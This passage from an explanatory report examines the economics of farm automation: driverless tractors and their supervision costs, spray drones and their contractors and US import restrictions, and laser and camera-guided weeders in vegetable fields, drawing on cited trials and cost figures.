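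Economists who model these machines often assume that each one needs a person's attention for 10 per cent of its working time. In principle one person could then run ten tractors, but machines would often stand waiting because several needed help at once. If tractors need help at unrelated moments, two or more out of four will need it at once about 5 per cent of the time. With ten tractors this rises to 26 per cent.

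In *The economics of US row crop production with large-scale autonomous machines*, Strine, Fiechter and Lowenberg-DeBoer (2025) tested whether such savings would pay on a typical large farm in Indiana. Their model farm grows maize and soybeans on 2,610 hectares, in fields of 54 hectares, with two large tractors, a sprayer and a combine. Besides the owner's time, it uses 1,536 hours of hired labour a year, which at $30 an hour comes to about $18 a hectare. By their figures, the machinery costs about $325 a hectare a year, and seed, fertiliser and herbicide average about $625. Hired labour is less than 2 per cent of all these costs combined.

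The model calculates when to plant and harvest to earn the most from the available land, machines and labour. Strine and colleagues ran it for 72,026 combinations of wages, technology costs and machine performance. In the case they consider most likely in the short term, each of the four powered machines needs $40,000 of extra hardware and works 18 hours a day instead of 12, at 80 per cent of a human driver's efficiency. A person attends to each machine 10 per cent of the time, and the manufacturer charges $7.41 per hectare for every operation.

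Under those assumptions, hired labour falls to 131 hours, but the farm earns $63 a hectare less than it would with drivers, mainly because of the manufacturer's fee. The fee costs about $68 a hectare over the year, nearly four times the whole bill for hired labour. Without it, the farm would earn about $5 a hectare more than with drivers.

The conclusion of *Are Autonomous Farm Machines Economically Ready Yet?* (Fiechter and Strine, 2026) is therefore sensitive to a fee that the researchers had to assume. They note that some companies advertise no such fee. On the other hand, Sabanto's $70,000 kit costs more than the $30,000 to $60,000 they allowed for hardware. Even with the best performance and the lowest fee, wages would have to exceed $44 an hour for autonomy to pay. In the short-term case, the threshold is above $140 an hour.

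The result is very different if the farm can't hire anyone. With ordinary tractors, the owner can then work only 1,084 of the 2,610 hectares but still pays for all the machinery. Autonomous tractors leave the farm about $1,550 a hectare better off. This is an extreme comparison, since a real owner would probably hire a contractor, rent out land or sell some machines. Fiechter, who used to farm, said on Purdue's podcast that when he complained he couldn't hire anyone, the reason may have been what he was willing to pay.

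### Longer days and freed hours

A stronger argument for driverless tractors is that they can work more hours when the weather is right. Indiana averages only 13 days fit for field work in April and 17 in May, and maize or soybeans planted late yield less. *Economics of autonomous equipment for arable farms* (Lowenberg-DeBoer, Franklin and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of British grain farms, estimated the value of extra working time on a model farm of 284 hectares. One more eight-hour day of tractor work in October, when the farm sows its winter crops, would add about £624 to income before fixed costs. A driver for that day would cost £78. By November, an extra day would add only £42.

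Running tractors for more hours a day helps only until something else limits the work. In Indiana, weather limits soybean harvesting to about 10 hours a day with or without a driver. With no limit on land, Strine and colleagues' short-term driverless machines could farm 3,528 hectares, against 3,262 with drivers, and the farm would earn about $107,000 more. But if machinery loses value in proportion to the area it works, the gain turns into a loss of about $85,000.

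The hours a driverless tractor frees can be worth more than the wages it saves. While Pottinger's driverless tractor sowed his autumn crops in 2025, the two people who would have driven it and brought the seed could help with the harvest. He found he no longer needed his second combine and sold it.

Some farmers may prefer to have no employees. The owner of the Indiana farm could work all 2,610 hectares without hiring anyone, but would earn about $213,000 a year less. An owner with no debts might accept part of that loss for a simpler life. Strine and colleagues compare this choice to buying a milking robot.

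### Could small tractors help small farms?

The British study had a much more favourable result than the Indiana one because it changed the tractor's size as well as removing the driver. It drew on Hands Free Hectare, Harper Adams University's autonomous crop project, whose team had fitted small conventional machines with satellite positioning and drone software.

Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues modelled farms of 66, 159, 284 and 500 hectares, each 90 per cent arable. They compared small, driverless 28-kilowatt tractors with tractors of 28, 112 and 221 kilowatts that had drivers.

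The driverless tractors could work 22 hours a day, and a person attended to each for 10 per cent of its time in the field. The table gives the cost of producing a tonne of wheat, including the owner's time.

| Farm size | Cheapest option with drivers | Driverless 28 kW tractors |
|---|---|---|
| 66 ha | £168 | £140 |
| 159 ha | £150 | £125 |
| 284 ha | £136 | £122 |
| 500 ha | £131 | £118 |

Large farms have an advantage today partly because they can spread the cost of a big tractor and its implements over more land. In the study, a full set of the largest conventional machines cost £723,500 and a driverless set about £91,000. The 500-hectare farm produced wheat for £19 a tonne less than the 159-hectare farm when both used tractors with drivers, but the gap fell to £7 with driverless tractors. Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues conclude that the pressure on farmers to "get big or get out" would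 diminish.

Most of this gain comes from cheaper machinery. On the 500-hectare farm, the driverless system needed 197 days of work a year from the owner and hired workers together, while the largest conventional tractor needed 122. Small tractors take up to five times as long to cover the same area, so even 10 per cent supervision takes many hours. People also still had to haul the grain at harvest. A farm that made this switch would hire more labour, at least until the hauling was automated.

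On the smallest farm, the owner's income was about £3,500 lower with the driverless tractor than with the same tractor and a driver. The owner also spent 53 fewer days on field work, so the driverless tractor is worthwhile only if that time is worth more than about £67 a day. On the 500-hectare farm in the model, small tractors with drivers gave the owner a higher income than the largest tractor did, but required 411 days of hired work. Real farmers rarely choose this option, which suggests that finding and managing temporary drivers costs more than the £9.75 an hour assumed in the model.

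### Fields and roads

A small tractor should have its greatest advantage over a large one in small, awkward fields. *Economic Implications of Field Size for Autonomous Arable Crop Equipment* (Al-Amin, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues, 2021) found that on farms with small fields, wheat cost £30 to £40 a tonne more to produce with conventional machines than with autonomous ones, and that tractors of 150 horsepower and above were not profitable.

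But someone has to move the machines between fields. Suppose a move by road takes half an hour per tractor. In a 54-hectare field, each tractor's move adds about 0.01 hours of labour per hectare. In a five-hectare field, moving one large tractor adds 0.1 hours per hectare and moving three small ones adds 0.3. That difference of 0.2 hours is larger than the 0.15 hours saved by having one person oversee four tractors, unless a single trailer can carry all three. A fleet of small tractors could therefore suit small fields joined by private tracks better than small fields scattered along public roads.

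Autonomy hardware also costs about the same on a small tractor as on a large one, as Strine and colleagues point out, so it is cheaper per hectare on the large one. The big manufacturers are automating large machines, while most of the roughly 350 start-ups working on crop robots make small ones. Conventional equipment is also still getting bigger. *Automation reaches new heights on farm* (Rance-Unger, 2026) describes a seed drill at a Canadian farm show that year that was 100 feet wide, 12 feet wider than the largest of a few years earlier. Tractors that can pull it start at around $850,000.

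### Who has to watch

A law that requires one supervisor per tractor can cancel the labour saving. If each tractor covers 5 hectares an hour, labour stays at 0.2 hours per hectare, and the farmer also pays for the autonomy. A rule that requires someone on site but lets that person supervise four tractors could still cut labour to 0.05 hours per hectare. The number of tractors each person may supervise therefore matters more than where that person works.

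The need for supervision especially affects the economics of small driverless tractors. If a small tractor takes five times as long as a large one, supervising it for 20 per cent of its working time takes as much labour as driving the large one. Cheaper machinery can offset some supervision beyond that level, and Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues found that their overall result held with up to 50 per cent on-site supervision. With constant supervision, costs may often exceed those of conventional farming, according to Maritan, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues (2022) in *Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots*. They also found cases where more supervision raised profits, possibly because a stopped machine would otherwise lose good planting hours.

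California has one of the strictest rules. In 2021, section 3441(b) of the state's workplace-safety code required human supervision on site. The state regulator, Cal/OSHA, has since consulted an advisory committee on autonomous farm vehicles, which can recommend a new rule but not adopt one. *Autonomous Tractor Field Operations*, a set of engineering notes, cites the committee's papers.

The European Union's 2006 Machinery Directive also generally required on-site supervision, according to a 2021 review by Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues. The EU adopted a replacement regulation in 2023 with specific requirements for autonomous machines, but TopAgrar wrote in November 2026 that Europe was only then creating its rules. Most sparsely populated regions with large farms have been more permissive about driverless machines inside fields, according to Strine and colleagues. No country allows them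 on public roads.

### Price, signal and trust

Farmers' doubts go beyond the law. *Fields of the Future*, a report by the technology company Hexagon, lists high prices, poor rural connectivity and farmers' scepticism as the main obstacles, according to FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026). Hexagon sells positioning equipment, and its report draws on machinery manufacturers rather than a survey of farmers, so it reflects what sellers hear and is weaker evidence of how common each doubt is. Connectivity is probably the easiest obstacle to check, and FarmingUK has separately reported that only 17 per cent of farmers have a reliable mobile signal across their farms. Pottinger pays for a satellite link as a backup, and Hexagon recommends tractors that process information on board and keep working safely when the connection drops.

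The manufacturers in the report expect hybrid tractors to come before farms with no drivers. A farmer would drive one to the field, switch it to autonomous mode for cultivating or sowing, and drive it home afterwards. This would comply with the ban on driverless tractors on public roads, and a farmer who didn't yet trust the machine could stay in the cab while it worked.

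## The spray drone

A spray drone is a small aircraft, usually with four to eight electric rotors around a tank of pesticide or liquid fertiliser. Unlike a tractor sprayer, it doesn't need firm ground and has no wheels to flatten the crop, which makes it useful over flooded rice paddies, terraced hillsides and tall maize. Manufacturers have sold far more spray drones than milking robots or driverless tractors.

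### From Japanese helicopters to Chinese fleets

Unmanned spraying began in Japan, where rice farmers were ageing and pesticide from crewed helicopters drifted onto houses beside the paddies. Yamaha delivered its first unmanned spraying helicopter, the R-50, in 1987 and the more capable RMAX ten years later. By the 2010s, unmanned helicopters sprayed more than a third of Japan's rice paddies. But they had petrol engines, weighed close to 100 kilograms and cost roughly $100,000. The early models were not yet robots, because a trained operator steered them by remote control.

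A multi-rotor drone steers by speeding up or slowing down its motors, so it doesn't need the delicate mechanism that a helicopter uses to change the angle of its blades as they spin. That makes it cheaper to build and repair, although it needs a computer to keep it level. By the 2010s, the phone and toy industries had made the necessary sensors and batteries cheap. The Chinese firm DJI, the world's largest drone maker, began research on spray drones in 2012 and set up a farm division in 2015, according to DJI Agriculture (2026). Its first model carried 10 kilograms of liquid. The T100, which DJI launched worldwide in July 2025 (DJI, 2025), carries about ten times as much and can also spread granules and lift loads.

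### What the drone does and what the operator does

The operator first maps the field by walking its edge with a satellite receiver, flying a camera drone over it or drawing the boundary on a tablet. The map also has to show poles, wires and trees. The operator then enters the height, speed, spray width and dose, and software plans parallel flight paths to cover the field.

In the air, the drone follows those passes using corrected satellite positions, as a driverless tractor does. Radar measures the distance to the crop below so that the drone can rise and fall with the slope, and other sensors look for obstacles. The pump has to match the speed:

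litres per minute = litres per hectare × width in metres × speed in km/h ÷ 600.

To apply 20 litres a hectare over an 8-metre width at 21.6 km/h, a spray drone must pump 5.8 litres a minute. When the drone slows for a turn, the pump slows with it.

A drone with an accurate pump can still dose a crop unevenly, because the liquid has to reach the plants. Sprayers101's *Wind and Flight Speed Shape Drone Spray Coverage* describes a trial that sampled spray from a T100 in three dimensions within a wheat crop. Coverage depended strongly on how the air pushed down by the rotors interacted with the wind and the flight speed. An operator who flies faster, or keeps spraying as the wind rises, may therefore treat the crop less evenly even though the tablet shows the field as completed.

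A drone spraying 5.8 litres a minute empties a 40-litre tank in about seven minutes. It flies back, someone swaps the battery and refills the tank, and the drone resumes where it stopped. People also choose the pesticide, mix it, judge the weather and watch the flight.

The spray drone counts as a farm robot because nobody steers each movement, though blanket spraying is among the simplest jobs for one. Spot spraying takes more judgement because a person or other software must first find the weeds. DJI Agriculture, which sells spray drones, reports that spot spraying on Brazilian pasture can cut herbicide use by up to 35 per cent.

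Refilling also limits how many drones one person can supervise. In 2024 the US aviation regulator allowed one pilot to fly three large drones at once, made by Hylio, a Texas company. If each drone needs two minutes of someone's time every 11 minutes, one person could keep at most five going, and only if no two landed at the same time.

### DJI's 600,000 drones

DJI Agriculture says more than 600,000 of its farm drones were in use worldwide at the end of 2025, up from an estimated 400,000 a year earlier (DJI, 2025). More than 320,000 of them were operating in China, according to company figures in Xinhua's *DJI Agriculture reports strong 2025 performance* (2025).

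These numbers come from the seller, and they look more like a running total of sales than a count of working machines. Xinhua reports that DJI had shipped over 200,000 farm drones in 2025 by mid-November. Adding those to the 400,000 of a year earlier gives 600,000, so the reported total excludes almost none of the drones that crashed, wore out or fell out of use. DJI described its 2024 fleet as 90 per cent larger than in 2020, which implies about 210,000 drones in 2020. If all of those had retired by the end of 2025, the working fleet would be below 400,000. DJI also reports 400,000 trained operators for 2024 and 600,000 for 2025, the same as the number of drones in each year, so at least one of the two series is probably estimated by a rule of thumb.

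The figure excludes drones from other manufacturers, including China's XAG and EAVision, and doesn't show how many hectares each drone treats. But even if only half of DJI's drones still fly, they outnumber the world's milking robots several times over.

Spray drones are spread unevenly, partly because of the law. The European Union generally prohibits spraying from the air, and exceptions come slowly. Italy's decree on drone spraying was delayed from March to the end of May 2026, which put most of that year's season at risk, according to DroneXL (2026).

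### Faster than a knapsack, slower than a tractor

The table compares four ways of spraying, using round numbers chosen for illustration. Hectares per hour equal the width in metres times the speed in km/h, divided by ten.

| Method | Spray width | Speed | Hectares per hour while spraying | Hectares per tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 1 m | 3.6 km/h | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Drone | 8 m | 21.6 km/h | 17 | 2 |
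| Tractor sprayer | 24 m | 12 km/h | 29 | 20 |
| Crewed aircraft | 20 m | 220 km/h | 440 | 60 |

Stops reduce all of these rates. If a drone spends four minutes turning, flying back and refilling for every seven minutes of spraying, it treats about 11 hectares an hour. A two-person crew then needs 0.18 hours of labour per hectare. A person with a knapsack sprayer, who has to refill it 20 times per hectare, might need four hours. A tractor sprayer that averages 20 hectares an hour needs 0.05 hours.

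Spraying by drone takes much less labour than spraying by hand, but more than spraying with a tractor. On large mechanised farms, drones are useful where the soil is wet, the crop is tall or a corner is awkward to reach, and they reduce trampling. They also require less capital. Farm Policy News' *FAA Exemption Expands Drone Use in Ag* (2024) gives a starting price of about $50,000 for Hylio's drones, compared with more than $300,000 for some conventional tractors. The comparison overstates the saving, since a tractor does many other jobs.

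DJI's T50 has a list price of around $18,000, according to DroneXL (2026). Batteries, a charger and a generator cost extra. One American user quoted in AgFunderNews' *Revolution Drones and Exedy Drones target US ag spray drone market* values a T50 at $35,000. If that sum buys a working set that lasts three years, it costs about $11,700 a year before repairs and energy. That is $117 a hectare for someone who treats 100 hectares a year and under $12 for someone who treats 1,000. A hectare sprayed five times counts as five.

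### Why contractors own the drones

A family that sprays half a hectare of rice five times a year has only 2.5 hectares of work a year for a drone. With labour at $2 an hour, the $35,000 set saves about $7.60 a hectare. By the rule for when a robot pays, it breaks even at around 1,500 treated hectares a year, or the spraying of 600 such families. At 11 hectares an hour, that takes less than 140 hours, which one crew could easily manage if the fields didn't all need spraying in the same week.

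Contractors solve part of that problem by travelling. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, describes pilots who buy drones and charge farmers for spraying. One team leader calls his pilots "migratory birds" because they move several times a year with the crops. They start with wheat, and from June to September they treat rice and maize.

Owning a drone is even harder in India. *A Review of Indian-Based Drones in the Agriculture Sector* puts the average farmer's income at about 78,000 rupees a year, roughly $1,000, and the price of an advanced drone at 500,000 rupees or more, which is over six years' income. Many farms are smaller than a hectare and would use the drone for only a few minutes at a time. Farmers can avoid the purchase by hiring a drone, and hiring has also brought larger machines to small farms.

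American contractors face a different problem, falling prices. Their industry says drones treated 16.4 million acres (6.6 million hectares) in 2025, up from 10.3 million (4.2 million hectares) in 2024. But AgFunderNews reports that the average price fell from $21 to $13 an acre, or from $52 to $32 a hectare. DroneXL (2025) puts 2024 revenue from drone services at about $215 million. Multiplying the 2025 area by the new price gives $213 million, so contractors seem to have done almost 60 per cent more work for about the same money. Prices fell partly because operators without the aviation certificate for crop spraying undercut the rest.

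At $32 a hectare, about $3 of which goes on labour, the $35,000 set breaks even at roughly 400 hectares a year. At the 2024 price it needed 240. Americans bought about 12,700 new drones in 2024 and 2025. If those were the whole fleet, each would have treated an average of 520 hectares in 2025. The actual average must have been lower, because older drones would have done some of the work. Many owners are probably close to the point where a drone stops paying for itself, unless they also count the value of having their own fields sprayed on the right day.

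### Hours, exposure and new jobs

On these figures, a drone crew needs about one twentieth of the labour of knapsack spraying. For the family with half a hectare, hiring one saves about 10 hours a year, worth $20 at $2 an hour. That is too little to change a household's income much, especially after paying the contractor. Any effect on off-farm work is more likely to come from timing, because someone with a job in a city can't easily go home whenever insects appear in the rice, and with a contractor they don't have to.

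Hiring out spraying may also replace other farm work. *Impact of pesticide outsourcing services on farmers' low-carbon production behavior* analysed a survey of 450 rice growers in the Chinese provinces of Ningxia and Shaanxi. It used separate equations for growers who hired the service and those who didn't, with a correction intended to account for hidden differences between them. Growers who hired out their spraying weeded by hand less often and used more herbicide. This is plausible, because cheap spraying makes hand weeding relatively expensive and contractors have no reason to recommend it. But the study covered hired spraying in general rather than drones, and its correction has the same weakness as the one in the American milking-robot study.

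The safety gain is easier to see. A person with a knapsack carries a tank that may leak and walks through wet leaves, while a drone crew can stand upwind at the edge of the field. The remaining danger is in mixing the pesticide. A drone that applies 20 litres a hectare instead of 300 needs a mixture 15 times as strong to deliver the same dose. A crew that treats 80 hectares a day handles as much pesticide in that day as the half-hectare family would in 32 years. The risk therefore falls on far fewer people, who are easier to train and equip than millions of smallholders, but a careless one may be exposed for months each year.

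Spray drones have created new work in flying, repair and teaching. DJI Agriculture reports 3,500 service centres and more than 7,000 certified instructors, and Sixth Tone describes a contractor who expanded into drone training and maintenance. Many of the 600,000 trained operators are farmers who fly a few days a year, so the number of jobs is smaller. At 0.18 hours a hectare, all the drone spraying in the United States in 2025 would take 1.2 million hours, or about 600 full-time jobs. Travel, paperwork and waiting for the wind to drop could multiply that several times, but it still would not be a large occupation.

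### The American restrictions

US imports of spray drones were already falling before the government restricted new models. During 2025, customs officers blocked DJI shipments on suspicion of forced labour, which the company denies. AgFunderNews reports that sales of new spray drones fell from about 8,950 in 2024 to 3,711 in 2025. American manufacturers' share of the market nearly quadrupled, but XAG and EAVision gained the most from DJI's absence.

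On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise radio equipment before anyone can sell it, stopped authorising new foreign-made drones and critical components, including motors and batteries. The stated reason was national security. Farmers may keep flying the drones they own, and dealers may still sell models authorised earlier, if they can get them. There are exemptions for drones with enough American content and for suppliers that the government approves individually. These include Ceres Air, a Vermont company, according to McNabb (2026), in *Military or Farm Tool?*

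Two proposals from July 2026 would go further. One would end imports and sales of XAG's existing models, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). The other, from the FCC (2026), would do the same for foreign drones that the agency classes as "military-grade". A drone qualifies if it can dispense pesticide or if it weighs 55 pounds (25 kilograms) or more at take-off, and a full-sized spray drone would meet both criteria. The FCC expects little economic harm because such drones are a minority of the drone market and are more often American-made than other drones. That does not describe farm spraying well. Chinese manufacturers may have had as much as 90 per cent of the American market for spray drones in late 2025, according to Reichenberger (2026), in *American-Made Drones Fly High*.

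According to TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it*, 98.6 per cent of commenters opposed the second proposal, though people who object are more likely to comment. *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban* (Timm, 2026) described the measure as still a proposal on 1 December 2026. The FCC proposes a delay of 180 days after publication, so even a rule published that month would not stop sales until about June 2027.

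Motors and batteries limit the production of replacements more than assembly capacity does. Hylio's plant near Houston can produce 5,000 drones a year, Reichenberger reports, which is more than the whole country bought in 2025. But Russell Hedrick, a North Carolina farmer who founded Revolution Drones, told AgFunderNews that he would have to make his drones 80 per cent smaller to use an American motor, and spoke of paying four times as much for batteries. Guardian Agriculture, near Boston, shut down despite raising more than $50 million for a large spray drone.

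Farmers' more immediate problem is spare parts. Hedrick warned that a broken T50 could become a "$35,000 paperweight". An American replacement can cost much more. One Nebraska farmer said he had paid about $80,000 for each of his fully equipped Hylio drones. At that price, a contractor charging $32 a hectare would need to spray about 920 hectares a year to break even over the same three years, more than twice as many as with the T50.

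## Weeding, thinning and transplanting machines in vegetable fields

Spray drones usually treat everything beneath them alike, which doesn't work in many vegetable crops because few herbicides kill the weeds without harming the crop. Organic growers can use hardly any herbicides, and chemical companies have little reason to develop new ones for these crops. Growing Produce's *Auto Weeders Becoming Potent New Tools in Vegetable Fields* puts the herbicide market for Californian tomatoes at under $20 million, compared with more than $5 billion a year for American maize. Crews therefore still weed vegetable fields with hoes, though machines that treat one plant at a time have begun to take over part of their work.

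### One pass over the row

Most of these machines are implements that a tractor pulls, usually with someone in the cab. Cameras photograph the bed under bright lamps, which remove shadows and allow work at night. An image-recognition model tells crop from weed, and a computer works out where the tool should strike. *A Review of Robotic Weeding Modalities for Site-Specific Weed Management* stresses that a laser weeder also has to correct for its movement between photograph and shot. During a 50-millisecond delay, a machine travelling at 3 km/h moves about 4 centimetres, enough to hit the wrong plant, while one at 0.5 km/h moves 7 millimetres.

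Weeding machines use blades, spray nozzles or lasers. *The Road to Automated Weeding of Vegetable Crops* (Smith, 2018) describes two European machines with a split knife that runs along the row, cutting out unwanted plants and opening around the ones to keep. Spot sprayers use small nozzles, some on turrets that swivel towards the weed. Carbon Robotics, a Seattle company, makes the best-known laser weeder. The original model is 6 metres wide and has 30 lasers, which burn each weed's growing point.

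Killing a crop plant usually costs much more than missing a weed, because a person can still remove the weed later. Suppose hoeing a missed weed costs 2 cents and losing a lettuce costs 50 cents. The machine should strike a plant only if it is at least 96 per cent likely to be a weed (0.50 ÷ 0.52). A threshold this high protects the crop but leaves more weeds for the crew.

Laser weeders sometimes hit the crop. At Braga Fresh, a large Californian vegetable farm, one shot the arugula because the varieties looked so different as they grew. Carbon Robotics took a day and a half to correct the model. In Wisconsin, wind bent young onions into the path of the beams.

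### Weed density and weed size

A laser has to stay on each weed long enough to kill it. *Laser weeding of common weed species* calculates that a 50-watt laser would need 0.8 seconds for a weed that requires the highest dose tested. With 300 weeds per square metre, that comes to four minutes for each square metre, or about four weeks of continuous work for a hectare. Commercial machines go faster by using more lasers and more power, but the same limit applies:

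hectares per hour = weeds killed per hour ÷ weeds per hectare.

Carbon Robotics' *LaserWeeder in Brassicas* reports the company's own broccoli trial, in which the machine covered 0.36 hectares an hour with about 90 weeds per square metre. If it hit every weed, it killed around 5,400 a minute. At that rate, it would cover 0.13 hectares an hour in a field with 250 weeds per square metre.

*Practical experiences with laser weeders and intelligent sprayers in vegetable crops* (Colquhoun, 2025) reports that a laser weeder can cover about four acres (1.6 hectares) an hour in onions with a million weeds an acre, or roughly 250 per square metre. The machine would have to kill about 67,000 weeds a minute to do that, so Colquhoun, a weed scientist in Wisconsin, was probably quoting a speed from a field with fewer weeds. Carbon Robotics advertises its newer model, which is up to 12 metres wide, as three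 times as fast as the original.

Speed is more of a bottleneck than accuracy. *Design of a six wheel suspension and a three-axis linear actuation mechanism* (Usama, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small research robot that detected 86 per cent of weeds and hit 97 per cent of its targets, but took 87 seconds per metre.

Larger weeds take longer to kill with a laser because they can have several growing points. Colquhoun's team found five or six on larger purslane plants. The team switched the laser off for nutsedge, which grows back from its roots. Braga Fresh's farming director considers 7 to 10 days after germination the ideal time to weed. The heavy machine can sink into the wet soil before then, and the weeds are too big afterward. The farm now staggers its sowing so that its fields don't all reach this stage together.

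### Thinning lettuce

Lettuce growers sow more seed than they need because many seeds fail to germinate. About two weeks later, workers hoe out the surplus seedlings (Vegetable Growers News, *Automated lettuce thinner might save growers money on labor*, 2011). A thinning machine uses the same cameras and tools as a weeder, but it also has to choose which healthy lettuces to keep so that they are evenly spaced. Removing the wrong seedling matters less in thinning if there is another beside it to keep.

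Automated thinners arrived in California's Salinas Valley around 2012, when growers there were running short of workers. By 2014 four companies made models that killed surplus lettuces and weeds with a spray, according to *Evaluation of Automated Lettuce Thinners* (Smith, Mosqueda and colleagues, 2014). *Automated lettuce thinners and next generation mechanization* (UC Weed Science, 2018) summarises field trials from 2014 and 2015 in which the machines cut labour from 18 hours a hectare to 5, with no effect on yield. Workers spent much of the remaining time removing "doubles", pairs of lettuces so close together that the machine had left both.

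Lasers may separate doubles better than spray thinners do. University of California farm advisers and a grower compared the two on two commercial fields. Crews needed 4.2 and 4.4 hours a hectare to remove doubles after a laser, and 7.3 and 11.1 hours after a spray thinner. The results come from Carbon Robotics' sales page *Precision Lettuce Thinning*, and a company is unlikely to advertise unfavorable results.

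### What independent trials found

Growing Produce reports on University of California trials of two camera-guided cultivators in lettuce, the Stout and the FarmWise Titan. An ordinary cultivator has to leave a band of soil 10 to 13 centimetres wide around the row uncultivated. The figures below are the hours of hand weeding still needed per hectare.

| Machine and site | Weeds removed from the row | Hours after it | Hours after an ordinary cultivator |
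|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, commercial farms | 32–69% | 24–27 | 28–58 |
| Stout, commercial farms | 53–99% | 11–21 | 25–28 |
| Stout, field station | 89% | 75 | 193 |

Neither machine reduced yields. On commercial farms, the Stout left roughly half the hand weeding and the Titan sometimes saved very little.

Lasers have controlled weeds better in trials. In spinach, peas and beets, they reduced the weight of weeds by more than 97 per cent compared with untreated plots and injured about 1 to 3 per cent of the crop, according to Rutgers University (2026). They worked less well on purslane and grasses. Several passes may be necessary because a laser, unlike a herbicide that stays in the soil, doesn't stop weeds that germinate after treatment.

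Growers gain more from a laser weeder where herbicides work poorly. In *Evaluation of Carbon Robotics Laser Weeder*, Tyson and Culpepper (2026) tested four laser passes in Georgia onions against cutleaf evening primrose, a weed that growers there find hard to control. In onions grown from seed, herbicides controlled 11 per cent of the weed and the laser controlled 99 per cent. In transplanted onions, herbicides controlled 99 per cent and the laser 95 per cent, so a grower with transplants would have had little reason to buy the machine.

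Lasers can also raise yields by replacing sprays that stunt the crop. On a commercial farm in Wisconsin, Colquhoun measured onion yields up to 31 per cent higher than with the standard herbicide programme. Besancon and Sosnoskie (2025) report in *From Conventional to Connected* that laser-weeded spinach in New York yielded 39 to 56 per cent more. That season was unusually bad for herbicides because heavy rain followed by heat had formed a hard crust on the soil, which the treated seedlings struggled to break through. In their onion trial, growth improved when lasers replaced some of the herbicide, but there was also more bulb rot with the least herbicide.

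The researchers are independent, although manufacturers lent some of them equipment. Their trials mostly measured weeds and yields, and Besancon and Sosnoskie say they are only now bringing in an economist. Most published evidence on costs therefore comes from growers and sellers.

### Spot spraying in field crops

Weeding a hectare of field crops with a tractor sprayer takes only about $1.50 worth of labour, so farmers have little labour to save. If herbicide costs $100 a hectare, a camera-guided sprayer that uses 60 per cent less saves $60 a hectare.

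The simplest systems detect any green plant on bare soil. One type shines blue light on the ground and opens a nozzle when a sensor detects the glow of chlorophyll. In Besancon and Sosnoskie's blueberry trial, it also sprayed the crop's new shoots because it could not tell them from weeds. Spraying within a growing crop requires cameras and a model that distinguishes one green plant from another.

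They expect such sprayers to save 40 to 90 per cent of the herbicide, depending on the crop and the weeds. Density alone can produce a range that wide. If each weed triggers a spray patch of area *a* square metres, and *d* weeds per square metre are scattered at random, then

share of the field sprayed = 1 − e^(−*d* × *a*).

With patches 20 centimetres square (*a* = 0.04), the saving is nearly 90 per cent at about 3 weeds per square metre and 40 per cent at 23. In a very weedy field, the patches overlap so much that the machine sprays almost everything. Herbicides that act through the soil also have to cover the whole field, and without one a spot sprayer may not keep up with the weeds. In a spinach trial by Besancon and Sosnoskie, spot spraying alone left as much weed cover as no treatment.

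### Prices and numbers

Besancon and Sosnoskie paid about $15,000 for their chlorophyll-sensing sprayer, and say small autonomous robots cost perhaps $20,000. More advanced sprayers and laser weeders cost $300,000 to $750,000, and the original laser weeder cost over $1 million.

Nobody publishes a full count of the laser weeders in use. Carbon Robotics claims more than 200 growers in 15 countries as customers but doesn't disclose how many machines are working. Besancon and Sosnoskie know of five in New York State, all in onions. In northern Europe, EU CAP Network, a European farm-policy network, mentions one grower in Denmark and one in Sweden. People's Daily Online's *AI laser weeder transforms soybean farming in Heilongjiang, NE China* (2026) shows one in China weeding black soybeans, a much less valuable crop than onions. The worldwide total is probably in the hundreds, far below the totals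 for milking robots or spray drones.

Sales may also be getting harder. In October 2026 Carbon Robotics laid off staff in several departments in the United States and abroad, citing economic conditions, but did not say how many (Schlosser, 2026, *Seattle ag-tech startup Carbon Robotics reduces workforce, citing economic conditions*).

### A laser weeder in organic salad leaves

Western Growers' *Specialty Row Crop Farms Cut Weeding Costs by ~40% with Laser Weeding* (2024) gives the most detailed accounts, from two Californian farms. Western Growers is a trade association, and both farms had chosen to buy a laser weeder and share their figures.

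Braga Fresh used to weed its organic spinach, arugula and other baby leaves entirely by hand. A crew of 25 took 90 minutes an acre, or 93 hours of work per hectare. The reported cost was $2,224 a hectare, or $24 per hour of work. After a pass with a laser weeder, the farm still spends $698 a hectare on hand weeding, or about 29 hours. The machine saves about 64 hours of hand weeding a hectare, worth $1,526.

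A $1.2 million laser weeder and a $205,000 tractor, spread over five years, plus $88,000 a year for service, come to $369,000 a year. Two operators, fuel and transport add $274 a hectare. Each machine covers 951 hectares a year, so by the rule for when a robot pays,

$369,000 ÷ 951 + $274 = $662 < $1,526.

The farm gains $864 a hectare, and the machine would break even at about 295 hectares a year. Braga Fresh covers three times that area, partly because it can run the machine 18 hours a day, six days a week. At 0.32 hectares an hour, covering that larger area takes about 27 weeks.

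A laser weeder is harder to pay off in a crop with fewer weeds. After ordinary cultivation, the lettuce fields in the Stout trials needed 25 to 28 hours of hand weeding a hectare. Even if a laser eliminated all of it, the saving would be about $640 a hectare, and the machine would have to cover around 1,000 hectares a year to break even. It would run faster in cleaner fields, so the break-even area is probably somewhat smaller.

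Triangle Farms, the second grower, found large differences between crops on the same farm. These are its weeding costs per hectare.

| Organic crop | Hectares | Hand only | Laser and hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakleaf lettuce | 142 | $4,450 | $1,405 |
| Spinach | 32 | $2,470 | $1,440 |
| Arugula | 32 | $1,730 | $1,110 |
| Romaine lettuce | 243 | $1,235 | $1,455 |

The farm reports a 40 per cent saving overall, about $430,000 a year, but nearly all of it comes from the oakleaf lettuce. The loss on romaine cancels the gains on spinach and arugula. The farm's former president attributes that loss to using the laser for thinning as well as weeding, and says camera-guided cultivators weeded the romaine more cheaply.

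Higher yields can matter more than savings on wages. Colquhoun says his Wisconsin onion grower expected a laser weeder to pay for itself in seven years, but it took a year and a half, largely because the onions were bigger and more plentiful.

### What happened to the weeding crews

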